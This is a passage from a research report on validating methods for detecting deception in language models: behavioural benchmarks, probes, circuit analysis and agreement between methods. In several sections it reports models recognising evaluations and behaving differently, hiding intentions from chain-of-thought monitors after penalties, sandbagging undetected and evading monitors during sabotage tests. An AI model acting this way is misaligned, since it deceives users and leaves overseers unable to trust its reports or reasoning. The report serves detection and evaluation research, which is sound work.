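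Friedman and Duede would look for the difference by varying the evidence and the stakes. Suppose the travel assistant has an old note that a hotel has a lift. It books the hotel for a customer with a heavy suitcase, but phones to check before booking it for a customer who uses a wheelchair. The evidence is the same in both cases, so this looks like acceptance.

However, an ordinary belief held with 95% confidence could explain it too. Say that phoning costs 5 units of effort, and that a wrong booking costs 20 for the first customer and 1,000 for the second. The expected loss from not phoning is

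$$0.05 \times 20 = 1 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.05 \times 1000 = 50,$$

so phoning is worthwhile only for the second customer. Researchers would need to vary the costs in small steps. A model with 95% confidence should start phoning when a wrong booking costs more than 100, and at 200 if phoning becomes twice as expensive. Newer evidence should move both points. If no single level of confidence fits the model's choices, acceptance becomes more plausible. But this assumes that the model weighs costs in roughly this way.

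Friedman and Duede also give an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish locate objects by sensing distortions in an electric field they produce. Researchers first studied the fish by applying signals across the whole body. They learned only after watching the fish hunt that such broad signals resemble communication from other fish, while prey produces narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they had missed in the earlier experiments. Similarly, someone studying a model's internals may choose the wrong inputs if they don't know what the model does in use.

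They want researchers to vary the prompt, the available tools, the earlier conversation and the model's training, and to use severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. A mistaken model would also give a false answer, so a single false answer is not a severe test of strategic deception. The table above comes closer, because a mistaken model and an obedient model would each produce a different row.

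This is a good argument for testing in many contexts, but a weaker one for preferring outputs to activations. Researchers can also take a probe reading each time they change the stakes. If the reading for "the hotel has a lift" stays the same while the assistant's choices change, they would learn something they wouldn't learn from the choices alone. Friedman and Duede themselves accept that internal methods are worth pursuing.

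### When the model recognises the test

The main reply to Friedman and Duede is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model deceives users 20% of the time in real use but never in tests it recognises, and it recognises 95% of tests. Researchers will then observe deception in only 1% of their runs. Varying the listener, the incentive and the instruction won't help if the model recognises every version.

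Developers already have to allow for models recognising when they are being tested. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a project with the evaluation group Apollo Research, trained two models to read and reason about rules against scheming before they acted. The rate of covert actions, meaning the deliberate withholding or distortion of relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. OpenAI cautioned that models' growing ability to recognise evaluations may have confounded the results. Thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter review of OpenAI's later safety report, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had.

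This is a strong reason to look inside the model. If the activations contain information that the model is being tested, researchers could try to remove that information and see whether the behaviour changes. But they usually train and test their probes in artificial settings too. A probe trained only on deception in obvious tests may be no more reliable in real use than the behaviour in those tests.

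### Labels made from behaviour

Probes also need labels, which researchers often get from behavioural tests. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses a prompt that gives the model a reason to lie, then asks about the same claim three times without that pressure. A language model acting as judge decides what each reply asserts. If the three unpressured replies agree and the pressured one contradicts them, MASK counts the pressured reply as a lie.

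MASK's method assumes that the model has the same belief in both contexts. Smith and colleagues tested this by telling Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They then wrote, "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" After most MASK prompts, Gemini dropped its character and identified itself correctly. After the Qwen prompt, it usually kept the false identity, and only extensive questioning or contrived prompts changed its answer. Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, MASK's method would label an honest answer as a lie.

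The researchers considered whether Gemini was just following the prompt, but rejected this because Gemini readily dropped the identity when it had been told to "pretend" to be Qwen. This doesn't fully settle the question. "You can stop roleplaying" clearly cancels an instruction to pretend, but a model told plainly that it is Qwen may not treat that identity as a role. Either way, researchers can't assume that a model's answer in one context reveals its belief in another.

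Asking a model what it believes in the original context lets it keep lying, but asking in a new context may measure a different belief. One way to avoid both problems is to check an action in the original context that the listener can't see, such as the entry in the company's record. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that one part of the MASK benchmark doesn't need a separate question about the model's belief, because the prompt already supplies the facts. But the label then assumes that the model believes the prompt, which is doubtful in the case of the guard under the White House.

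MASK's labels also cover only one claim per conversation. In one example, the model played a church's assistant who knew about a rodent infestation, and a visitor asked whether the staff were aware of any rodents. The model said they were, but invented a professional pest control service and claimed that the rodents stayed well away from the sanctuary. MASK labelled the reply honest because the chosen claim covered only whether the staff knew. When Smith and colleagues had a language model judge whole transcripts, it often disagreed with MASK's labels. This may not matter much for comparing how often different models lie, which was MASK's purpose, but it matters more for testing a detector, because correctly flagging the invented details would count as a false alarm.

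Sometimes a model appears to conceal a fact that it was never given. Gupta and colleagues audited DeceptionBench, which has 150 scenarios with six versions of the prompt for each. In 27 scenarios (18%), at least one version left out the necessary ground truth. In one scenario, a client asks an associate to show the tax authority a certificate for a $50,000 donation. The judge was told that the client never made the donation, but the model wasn't. In another, the model had to advertise a summer school's "guaranteed overseas internships", and only the judge was told that they didn't exist. A model that followed these instructions would look deceptive even though it had no reason to doubt what it wrote.

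The share of faulty prompts could be much lower than 18%, since a scenario counts if even one of its versions is faulty. The missing facts are also easy to add. Still, DeceptionBench had this problem despite reporting 97.1% agreement with human raters. Such agreement can show that a judge rates answers as people do, but not that the model had the information it needed to lie.

### Self-report and chain of thought

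Asking a model why it gave an answer produces more behaviour, which needs interpreting like the rest. In Shkolnikov's example, a user asks a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", then later asks for the number. Suppose researchers always select the model's highest-scoring token until that final question, then sample the answer at random. The model's state is identical in every run up to the question, yet the answer may be 7 in one run and 3 in another, so the model can't have settled on different numbers beforehand. Its report of an earlier choice is therefore not evidence that it made one, and the same applies when it explains a past action.

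Chain of thought is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Researchers have found it more useful than explanations given afterwards because it comes before the action and can influence it. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* reports that OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that models often stated their intentions openly, with phrases such as "Let's hack". Smith and colleagues say that a written plan to deceive usually makes it clear how to label the behaviour. They add that current models have needed to write out their reasoning to carry out complicated plans, so the most sophisticated known cases of deception came with a written record.

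Researchers can also test whether a model's written reasoning affects its behaviour. *The Point of No Return* (2026) put models in situations where deception would benefit them, such as being paid per instruction to give directions, but never asked them to deceive. The researchers cut the reasoning off after chosen sentences and generated 50 new continuations from each point. The share that ended in deception often stayed steady over many sentences, then changed abruptly after a particular one. This identifies where deception becomes likely without relying on the model's account of its motives.

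Researchers can mislabel deceptive runs as honest if they treat the absence of a written plan as evidence of honesty. Suppose a model deceives in 100 runs and writes down its intention in 60 of them. If the labels come from the chain of thought, a detector that only recognises talk of deception will appear to catch every case, although it misses 40. Training can also make the chain of thought less informative. In the OpenAI study, models penalised for bad thoughts learned to hide their intentions and continued to misbehave.

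OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published on 3 September 2026 with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform undetected, and it sometimes got past monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

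These findings came largely from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, so they don't show that it usually hides its intentions. OpenAI found no evidence of messages concealed in ordinary-looking text, and found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than Sol. The business magazine Inc. Russia reported that a later OpenAI study attributed the decline in readable reasoning partly to model design, training methods and efforts to save computation. In some of the study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

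The decline affects how researchers should label examples. A written plan to mislead a user is still good evidence of deception, provided the model isn't playing a role. But a chain of thought without such a plan is now weaker evidence of honesty, especially in a model that can leave the plan out.

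## Checking whether the methods agree and what agreement shows

Suppose a probe flags the travel assistant's answer about the pool as deceptive, and a behavioural test does too. The evidence added by the second flag depends on how often the two detectors are wrong about the same answers.

### What a second alarm is worth

Suppose 10% of the assistant's answers are deceptive, and each detector flags 80% of deceptive answers and 10% of honest ones. Of 1,000 answers, 100 are deceptive and 900 are honest. The probe flags 80 of the deceptive answers and 90 of the honest ones, so 80 of its 170 flags (47%) are correct.

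If the two detectors' errors are independent, the behavioural test also flags 80% of the 80 deceptive answers that the probe flagged, which is 64, and 10% of the 90 honest ones, which is 9. The probability that an answer flagged by both detectors is deceptive is then 64/73, or 88%. If the detectors make identical errors, the behavioural test flags the same 170 answers as the probe, and the probability stays at 47%.

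Most pairs of detectors fall somewhere between these extremes. The general formula is the earlier one for precision, with joint rates in place of single ones:

$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid \text{both alarms}) = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the base rate of deceptive answers, $s$ is the share of deceptive answers that both detectors flag, and $f$ is the share of honest answers that both flag. If $\pi$ is 10%, $s$ is 70% and $f$ is 5%, the share of jointly flagged answers that are deceptive is 0.07/(0.07 + 0.045), or 61%.

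| Evidence | Rate on deceptive answers | Rate on honest answers | Probability of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| Two alarms, independent errors | 64% | 1% | 88% |
| Two alarms, partly shared errors | 70% | 5% | 61% |
| Two alarms, identical errors | 80% | 10% | 47% |

The detectors' errors have to be independent among the honest answers and, separately, among the deceptive ones. Across all answers, two good detectors should be correlated because both respond to deception. To check for shared errors, researchers can run both detectors on answers they know to be honest and count how many both flag. In this example, both would flag about 9 of 900 honest answers if their errors were independent, and 45 if their errors were partly shared.

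A shared weakness also limits how much adding detectors can help. Suppose 5% of the 900 honest answers contain something that sets off every detector, such as an actor's line. Adding detectors won't remove these 45 false alarms. Even if every detector also flags all 100 deceptive answers, the probability that an answer flagged by all of them is deceptive can't exceed 100/145, or 69%.

Two alarms can even be weaker evidence of deception than one. If both detectors flag the same 90 honest answers but each misses a different 20 deceptive ones, only 60 deceptive answers set off both alarms. The probability that an answer flagged by both is deceptive is then 60/150, or 40%.

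In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon distinguish two kinds of independence that people often confuse. Lines of evidence are ontically independent if they depend on different materials, assumptions or theories, while probabilistic independence concerns how their results vary together. Stegenga and Menon argue that ontic independence, as people usually understand it, isn't enough to justify extra confidence when lines of evidence agree. For example, a probe uses activations and a behavioural test uses text, yet the same harmless recital can trigger both.

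### How errors come to be shared

Labels are the most common source of shared error. If researchers train a probe on MASK's labels, the probe will learn from any honest answers that MASK wrongly labeled as lies. The probe and MASK may then agree because both misclassify similar honest answers as lies.

Using the same prompts for every method can also make the results agree for the wrong reason. Suppose a team uses one set of 200 prompts for a probe, a patching experiment and a behavioural test, and the deceptive prompts happen to mention money more often. The probe may learn to detect money, the patching experiment may find components that process it, and the model may behave differently when money is mentioned. The three results would then agree because of money rather than deception.

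Two probes at the same layer read the same vectors, so both may detect an instruction to lie rather than deception if the instruction is easier to find. Ablating either probe's direction has the same problem. Language-model judges can also cause shared errors, which are harder to notice because a team may use one judge at several stages, for example to filter the training data, label the behavioural results and score the output after an intervention. If the judge treats evasive wording as deception, every stage will have the same bias.

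Distortion can also come from the geometry of the activations. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) compared four measures of how far a model shares its internal representations across languages. The measures gave different results for the 21 models tested, apparently because activation vectors tend to cluster in a narrow cone. The researchers then compared each measure with something outside the activations, how well the models transferred skills from one language to another. Only one measure's correlation with transfer, 0.90, survived controls for model size, model family and differences between tasks.

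In that study, the distortion made the measures disagree, which alerted the researchers. If it had affected all four measures in the same way, the measures would have agreed and the researchers might not have looked further. The control for size matters for a similar reason. Any two quantities that grow with a model's size will correlate across models, whatever they measure.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

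To count joint false alarms, researchers need answers they know to be honest. Psychologists seldom have anything comparable, so they look for shared error by measuring a second concept with the same methods. Campbell and Fiske (1959) set out this approach in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, where "trait" means what this report calls a concept.

Suppose parents and teachers each rate a group of children for honesty and for diligence. Agreement between the parents' and teachers' ratings of honesty is evidence of convergent validity. But a teacher who likes a child may give that child high ratings for everything. In that case, the teacher's ratings of honesty will match the teacher's ratings of diligence more closely than they match the parents' ratings of honesty. The teacher's ratings would then reflect how much the teacher likes each child more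 than how honest the child is.

A full matrix has every method measure every concept, and contains the correlation between each pair of measurements. Campbell and Fiske's criteria put these correlations in order. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies them to assessments of physical strain in factory work, gives the main ones:

- A measure should correlate most strongly with a repetition of itself. This is its reliability.
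- Two methods that measure the same concept should correlate substantially.
- That correlation should be higher than the correlation between different concepts measured by different methods.
- It should also be higher than the correlation between different concepts measured by the same method.

The last criterion is usually the hardest to meet. Here is an invented matrix for deception and role-play. A team has scored 500 transcripts for each concept, using both a probe and a behavioural test. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which the team got by scoring each transcript twice with different wordings of the test.

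| | Deception, probe | Role-play, probe | Deception, behaviour | Role-play, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deception, probe** | (0.90) | | | |
| **Role-play, probe** | 0.62 | (0.91) | | |
| **Deception, behaviour** | 0.45 | 0.30 | (0.80) | |
| **Role-play, behaviour** | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.35 | (0.82) |

The probe and the behavioural test correlate 0.45 for deception and 0.50 for role-play, which is higher than the correlations between different concepts measured by different methods (0.30 and 0.28). But this isn't enough to show that both probes work. The two probes correlate 0.62 with each other, so the deception probe has more in common with the role-play probe than with the behavioural test for deception. The behavioural tests don't have this problem, since they correlate only 0.35 with each other. Perhaps both probes respond whenever the assistant isn't speaking as itself.

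The team could add examples of honest role-play and of deception without role-play to the probes' training data. If the diagnosis is right, the 0.62 should fall and the 0.45 should rise. If both fall, the probe's agreement with the behavioural test may have come from role-play.

The second concept largely determines how demanding this test is. Role-play is a good choice because it is a likely confound. If the team had chosen arithmetic, the deception probe would almost certainly have passed. If most of the deceptive transcripts involve role-play, even perfect measures of the two concepts will correlate, so the team should include roughly equal numbers of transcripts with both concepts, only deception, only role-play, and neither.

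Unreliable measures complicate the comparison, because random error lowers every correlation. A standard correction in psychology divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For deception this gives

$$\frac{0.45}{\sqrt{0.90 \times 0.80}} = 0.53,$$

so noise explains only a small part of the disagreement. With reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.45, the same 0.45 would have become 0.95, and the team would have had reason to improve the measures before doubting the concept.

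*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies these criteria to 56 AI benchmarks. It checks whether models rank in a similar order on benchmarks meant to measure the same concept, and whether those rankings correlate more strongly than rankings for different concepts. Psychologists have also developed statistical models that try to separate the contributions of concept and method. According to *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, these models often fail to reach a solution or leave the two contributions hard to distinguish. The paper's own proposal keeps the logic of the original guidelines. For a matrix as small as the one above, comparing the numbers by eye is a reasonable start.

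### Circuits for different tasks

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, collected most of what such a comparison needs for circuits, with six tasks in place of concepts: addition, Boolean logic, the "John and Mary" task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easier and a harder set of multiple-choice science questions. They studied five models with about 2.6 to 4 billion parameters and used 1,000 prompts per task to find the circuits.

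The researchers scored components with two methods related to edge attribution patching, EAP-IG and RelP. EAP-IG averages the gradient over five points along the path between the clean and corrupted prompts, so a near-zero gradient at one point matters less. RelP changes the rules for passing the gradient back through the network. In the main comparison, the researchers kept the top 10% of components for each prompt and defined a task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of the prompts.

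To compare two circuits, they divided the number of components in both by the number in either, a measure called the Jaccard index:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two circuits of 20 components share 8, they contain 32 different components in total, so the index is 8/32, or 0.25. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with single neurons from the MLP blocks instead of whole attention heads and blocks. The average overlaps were as follows.

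| Circuits compared | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, EAP-IG and RelP | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Different tasks, both EAP-IG | 0.56 | At most 0.12 |
| Different tasks, both RelP | About 0.38 | At most 0.12 |

By Campbell and Fiske's criteria, the first row should have the highest figures. For heads and MLP blocks it has the lowest, so we can predict a circuit's contents better from the method that produced it than from the task. In the Gemma models, EAP-IG gave identical circuits for Boolean logic and the "John and Mary" task.

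Li and Subramani also tested the circuits by ablation. For each task, they measured how much accuracy fell when they removed the task's own circuit, then subtracted the average fall when they removed the circuits of the other five tasks. They call the difference the specificity gap. For heads and MLP blocks, it was only 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with RelP, so removing another task's circuit did about as much damage on average as removing the task's own. For neurons, the gap was 29.4 points with EAP-IG and 26.8 with RelP. The pattern was the same when they used mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

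The circuits of heads and blocks would still have passed the usual control. Removing a circuit found with EAP-IG reduced accuracy far more than removing a random set of components of the same size and composition, and the average difference was 56% of the original accuracy. But a component that is necessary for every task will pass this control for every task. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits. Fourteen of them were MLP blocks, and one of the three attention heads attended mostly to the start of the text, regardless of the task.

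Neuron circuits are more specific but much less consistent. With EAP-IG, the task's circuit typically covered 89% of the heads and blocks selected for a single prompt, but only 4% of the neurons. Two prompts for the same task mostly lead to different neurons, so neuron circuits have low reliability in the terms of the matrix. Sparse autoencoder features, which Li and Subramani tried in one Gemma model, were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

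### How far the overlap figures can be trusted

Part of the 0.56 follows from the size of the circuits. Gemma-2-2B, one of the two Gemma models in the study, has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks. EAP-IG selects about 24 components for each prompt, nearly all of them MLP blocks. Any two sets of 23 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 20, so their overlap is at least 20/26, or 0.77, whatever the tasks are.

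The circuit sizes that Li and Subramani report imply that circuits for different tasks overlap on average by about 0.8 in the two Gemma models and by 0.35 to 0.45 in the other three. In the two Llama models, the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by 0.15 to 0.45, depending on the task. In the Llama models, therefore, the method influences the circuit more than the task does by a much smaller margin than the averages suggest.

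The tasks may also share real computations. Three of the six are multiple-choice, and the two sets of science questions come from the same source, so we should expect some overlap. Li and Subramani suggest that models may reuse general-purpose parts for many behaviours. If so, a circuit that overlaps with others could describe the network accurately but show little about what is special about one task. The two methods also estimate slightly different effects. RelP approximates copying clean activations into the corrupted run, while EAP-IG averages over the path between the runs. But both methods used the same prompts and the same output measure, which should have made their circuits more similar.

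A complete matrix would also include the overlap between an EAP-IG circuit for one task and a RelP circuit for another. If that overlap were 0.23 too, the two methods' agreement on a single task would not be evidence that they had found anything specific to that task.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show how much such figures can depend on details. They trained small transformers to predict the next step of a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights had to be zero. They selected the ten most important attention heads in each model. The two lists had an overlap of 0.67 on problems that both models solved, which seems to show that the models share a circuit.

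But many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties by taking heads in numerical order. If 50 heads tie for first place in both models, for example, taking the first ten in order gives the same list twice and an overlap of 1, while taking ten at random for each model would usually give only about two heads in common. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell from 0.67 to 0.03.

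For groups of connections, the overlap between the two models was 0.16, about the same as a random baseline that took the scores into account. When a circuit was extracted twice from the same model, the overlap was 0.78 to 0.80, but the random baseline was 0.75 to 0.77. An overlap of 0.78 can therefore be close to chance, depending on how many groups there are to choose from.

We should also compare the overlaps in Li and Subramani's table with chance. Two random sets that each contain 10% of a network's components have an expected overlap of about 0.05. If each set contains 1% of the network's neurons, roughly the size of the neuron circuits in Gemma-2-2B, the expected overlap is about 0.005. Relative to chance, the overlap of 0.16 for neurons is therefore much stronger agreement than the higher overlap of 0.23 for heads and blocks.

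The ablation results don't depend on how researchers count overlap, so they are the better evidence that circuits of heads and blocks lack discriminant validity. Sheng and Fu's ablations show that circuits don't always lack it. In the sparse model, they took problems that combined two simpler proof rules and removed the components that belonged to the circuit for the combined problem but not to the circuits for its simpler parts. Accuracy on the combined problems fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the simpler problems stayed at 99.5% or higher. The effect was therefore specific to the combined problems, though much weaker on some of them than on others.

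Sheng and Fu ask researchers to report their rules for extracting circuits and breaking ties, the level at which they compared the circuits, and a random baseline. Sheng and Fu's own experiments used small models and artificial proofs. Li and Subramani's tasks also have short, definite answers. Neither study shows how well two methods would agree about a circuit for deception.

### Probes and elicited beliefs

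*Telling FIBS* provides better evidence that probes and behaviour agree. It trained probes on statements that contradicted either something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact. It then tested whether the probes also worked on statements that contradicted something the model apparently believed, where a reader couldn't see the contradiction in the transcript. This is a useful test of convergent validity because the training labels and the test labels came from different kinds of evidence.

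In one test, the researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question ten times and kept the question only if the model chose the same letter every time. They treated this letter as the model's belief. They then added a hint from an "answer key" that pointed to another letter, and sampled up to 16 answers. They paired answers to the same question, one matching the earlier belief and one following the hint. They discarded answers that mentioned the key, and hid the model's reasoning from the probes. Between 197 and 601 questions remained for each model.

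The probes scored a follow-up exchange. The researchers asked a question such as "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?", filled in "Yes" and then "No" as the model's reply, and took the difference between the probe's two scores. Anything that affects both scores equally, such as the topic, cancels out. The most complex probe, a small transformer that took input from several layers and many tokens, had an AUROC close to 1 on most of the models.

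The answers in each pair had the same question and hint, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the prompt. But the probe may have detected that the model had followed the hint, whether or not the model believed the answer was false. A model that trusts answer keys might have come to believe the hinted answer. To separate these explanations, researchers could tell a model beforehand either that the key is unreliable or that it comes from an expert. The model would have reason to change its belief only in the second case.

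A much simpler method often did as well. The researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying that the hint had changed its answer. This was as accurate as the best probe on most of the larger models, though the probe was better on three of the smaller or less capable ones. The agreement on the larger models is reassuring, but the methods aren't independent, since both relied on the same follow-up question and on closely related activations.

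The second test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China are known to make false statements. The researchers had a Claude model from Anthropic judge the answers because it didn't share those models' censorship. This avoids one shared error, since a judge with the same training might have accepted the same falsehoods. All four types of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

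These results are encouraging but probably overstate how well the probes work. The researchers kept only answers that the judge rated above 90 or below 10 on a 100-point scale of deceptiveness, which excluded the answers where detection would be harder. The judge also assessed whether the answers were false, not whether the model believed they were false, and a model trained mostly on one account of an event might believe that account even if it is false. Answers that repeat an official position may also differ in style from those that don't, so researchers should test the probes on truthful answers written in an official style.

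To complete the matrix, researchers would need several concepts as well as several methods. Personality traits are a convenient choice because a method called persona vectors makes many comparable directions easy to produce. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait and finds the trait's direction by subtracting averages, as the simplest probes do. Other researchers have used it to build ten vectors for the five traits of a standard personality model, one for each end of each trait.

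Suppose researchers build vectors for flattery and for malice, and measure both traits in the behaviour of many versions of a model. The flattery vector should predict flattery better than it predicts malice, and better than the malice vector predicts flattery. A high correlation between the flattery vector and flattering behaviour wouldn't be enough, because both vectors might track how far a model has drifted from its usual manner. Vectors for opposite ends of a trait allow a further check, since an increase along one should go with a decrease along the other. If the judge who rates the behaviour uses the same description of flattery that the researchers used to build the vector, the vector and the ratings may agree because they share a poor definition.

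### The dispute over robustness

Philosophers of science have long debated how strongly agreement between methods supports a hypothesis. In *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (2009), Jacob Stegenga calls a hypothesis robust when evidence from multiple techniques with independent background assumptions supports it. William Wimsatt argued in 1981 that results are more likely to be true if they hold across models with different assumptions. Most philosophers who write about evidence have praised robustness, at least in passing.

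The physicist Jean Perrin's work on Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, is a favourite example of agreement between methods. Several very different experiments gave nearly the same figure. Unrelated errors were very unlikely to produce that figure every time, because the experiments could have given so many other values. Two deception detectors, by contrast, usually give a yes or a no, and can easily agree by accident. Researchers could use a stricter test, such as checking whether a probe's reading rises at the same sentence where the model's behaviour becomes deceptive.

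Stegenga objects that different methods often disagree, producing what he calls discordant evidence. Robustness gives us a reason to believe a hypothesis when all the methods support it, but we can't use it to decide what to believe when some of them don't. He also doubts that there is a coherent way to combine very different kinds of evidence. If he is right, cases where the methods agree may be too rare, or too carefully selected, to serve as a model for the rest.

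Defenders of robustness reply that it is valuable as an aim, because researchers who expect their methods to agree will treat a disagreement as a reason to look for an error or refine the hypothesis. Others make the narrower claim that agreement helps rule out the possibility that a result comes from the biases of a single procedure. This narrower claim seems right for interpretability. It does not extend to errors that the procedures share, and researchers can use it to identify which errors a new method should avoid.

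Stegenga's objection has less force when researchers know the detectors' error rates. Take the two detectors from the start, with independent errors, and suppose the probe raises an alarm while the behavioural test doesn't. This happens with 16% of deceptive answers (0.8 × 0.2) and 9% of honest ones (0.1 × 0.9), so the probability of deception is

$$\frac{0.16 \times 0.1}{0.16 \times 0.1 + 0.09 \times 0.9} = 0.16.$$

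The disagreement leaves the probability slightly above the base rate of 10%, and calculating this requires no special theory of conflicting evidence. But researchers rarely know the error rates, which are hard to estimate without labels known to be correct. Combining a positive probe result with a failed circuit search is even harder. Circuit searches have no agreed false positive rate for deception, and a failed search may mean that the model isn't deceiving, that the search missed the mechanism, or that the probe and the circuit concern different concepts.

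## Revising the concept when the methods disagree

When a probe and a circuit search give conflicting results on deception, researchers can correct one of the methods, revise the concept, or conclude that the model has no such state. They need further results to choose.

A faulty method should also fail on cases with known answers, or give results that change with some irrelevant detail, as Sheng and Fu's circuits changed with the rule for breaking ties. Fixing the method should then remove the disagreement without changing the definition. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that truth probes worked well across short conversations that ended on a lie, but poorly on longer ones where the lie came earlier. Adding the same phrase to the end of every conversation helped significantly. Since the definition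 of a lie hadn't changed, at least part of the problem was how the researchers read the activations.

If the concept is defined wrongly, the errors should follow a pattern researchers can describe. For example, a probe that misclassifies every negated sentence is responding to something systematic. Relabeling the same data to fit a revised definition should remove the errors, and it should also improve the results of methods that weren't used to choose the new labels.

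It is hardest to show that the model has no such state, because the search may have missed it. Researchers would need methods that find comparable states in the same model, and an explanation of the behaviour that doesn't require the state. The secret-number game is a rare clear case, because the model's varying answers rule out an earlier choice. The conclusion also depends on how the state is defined. The chess program, for example, has no internal variable for discovered attacks, but an opponent can still predict them.

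### Improving a standard without a better one

The philosopher Hasok Chang describes an older version of this problem in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To check that the mercury in a thermometer expands evenly as it gets hotter, a scientist would already need a reliable way to measure temperature. Chang's solution is epistemic iteration, in which people start from a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the new standard to correct the old one.

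The first thermometers had no numbers, and people trusted them because they roughly agreed with touch. Scientists used them to find events that happen at a steady temperature, such as ice melting, and built numbered scales on these fixed points. In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same kind with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different types of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. He could therefore prefer air to mercury without knowing the true temperature. The coherence test for beliefs similarly doesn't require knowing which statements are true.

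Researchers could also improve their deception labels iteratively. Suppose a probe flags the church assistant's invented pest control service, which MASK labelled honest. A person rereads the reply and corrects the label, and the team retrains the probe. But if the team rereads only the replies on which the probe and the labels disagree, the labels will drift towards the probe's errors, so the team should also reread a random sample of the replies on which the two agree.

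William Bechtel and Robert Richardson describe a more drastic kind of revision in *Discovering Complexity* (1993). Scientists looking for the mechanism behind a phenomenon sometimes find they have described the phenomenon wrongly, and have to change the description to fit what they found. Memory is one example. Some patients with amnesia got better at a task with practice, although they couldn't remember practising it. Psychologists now separate memory for events from memory for skills.

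Williams and colleagues add that a network may have no single correct division into parts, because the most useful division depends on the researchers' goal, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. We should therefore judge a redrawn concept by what it helps researchers predict and do.

### Black and white, mine and yours

A clear example of a successful revision in interpretability comes from Othello, a game in which players place black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board and turn over any opposing discs they enclose. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to continue lists of legal moves without showing it a board. They also trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes reached up to 98.7% accuracy, but linear probes reached only about 75%.

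In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the linear probes but changed the labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, accuracy rose to 99.5%.

A nonlinear probe can recover a disc's colour even when no linear probe can. Suppose the first entry of a vector is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and the second is 1 if Black moves next and −1 if White does. A black disc then gives (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and a white disc gives (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both colours average (0, 0), so no direction separates them, though the first entry separates "mine" from "yours". A nonlinear probe can recover the colour by multiplying the two entries, which gives 1 for black and −1 for white. The linear probe's 75% is about what it would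 score by identifying every empty square and assigning colours at random to the rest, since about half the squares are empty on average over a whole game.

Nanda and colleagues then used the new directions to intervene. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added the "mine" direction for that square at every layer, and compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test cases, the intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Li and colleagues had already reduced it to 0.12 with more complicated edits based on nonlinear probes, so the new labels mainly made intervention much simpler. Some attention heads also attended only to one player's moves, which is evidence for the new labels that doesn't depend on the probes.

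The model's internal representation of the board doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of a game, the model sometimes computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board state, and this became more common towards the end. It may have a shortcut for when the board is nearly full. Altering the board representation still changed its moves in these positions, so it seems to use both the representation and the shortcut.

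The revision has held up reasonably well. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports linear probes for "mine" and "yours" with accuracies from 90.8% to 99.5%, depending on the layer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models were trained on the game and that an unsupervised method recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy. This result is good evidence that such models learn the board's layout, but it doesn't favour one set of labels over the other.

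Othello is an unusually easy case, because anyone can work out the board from the list of moves. Both sets of labels were correct, and researchers only had to find out which one the network used.

### Truth and negation

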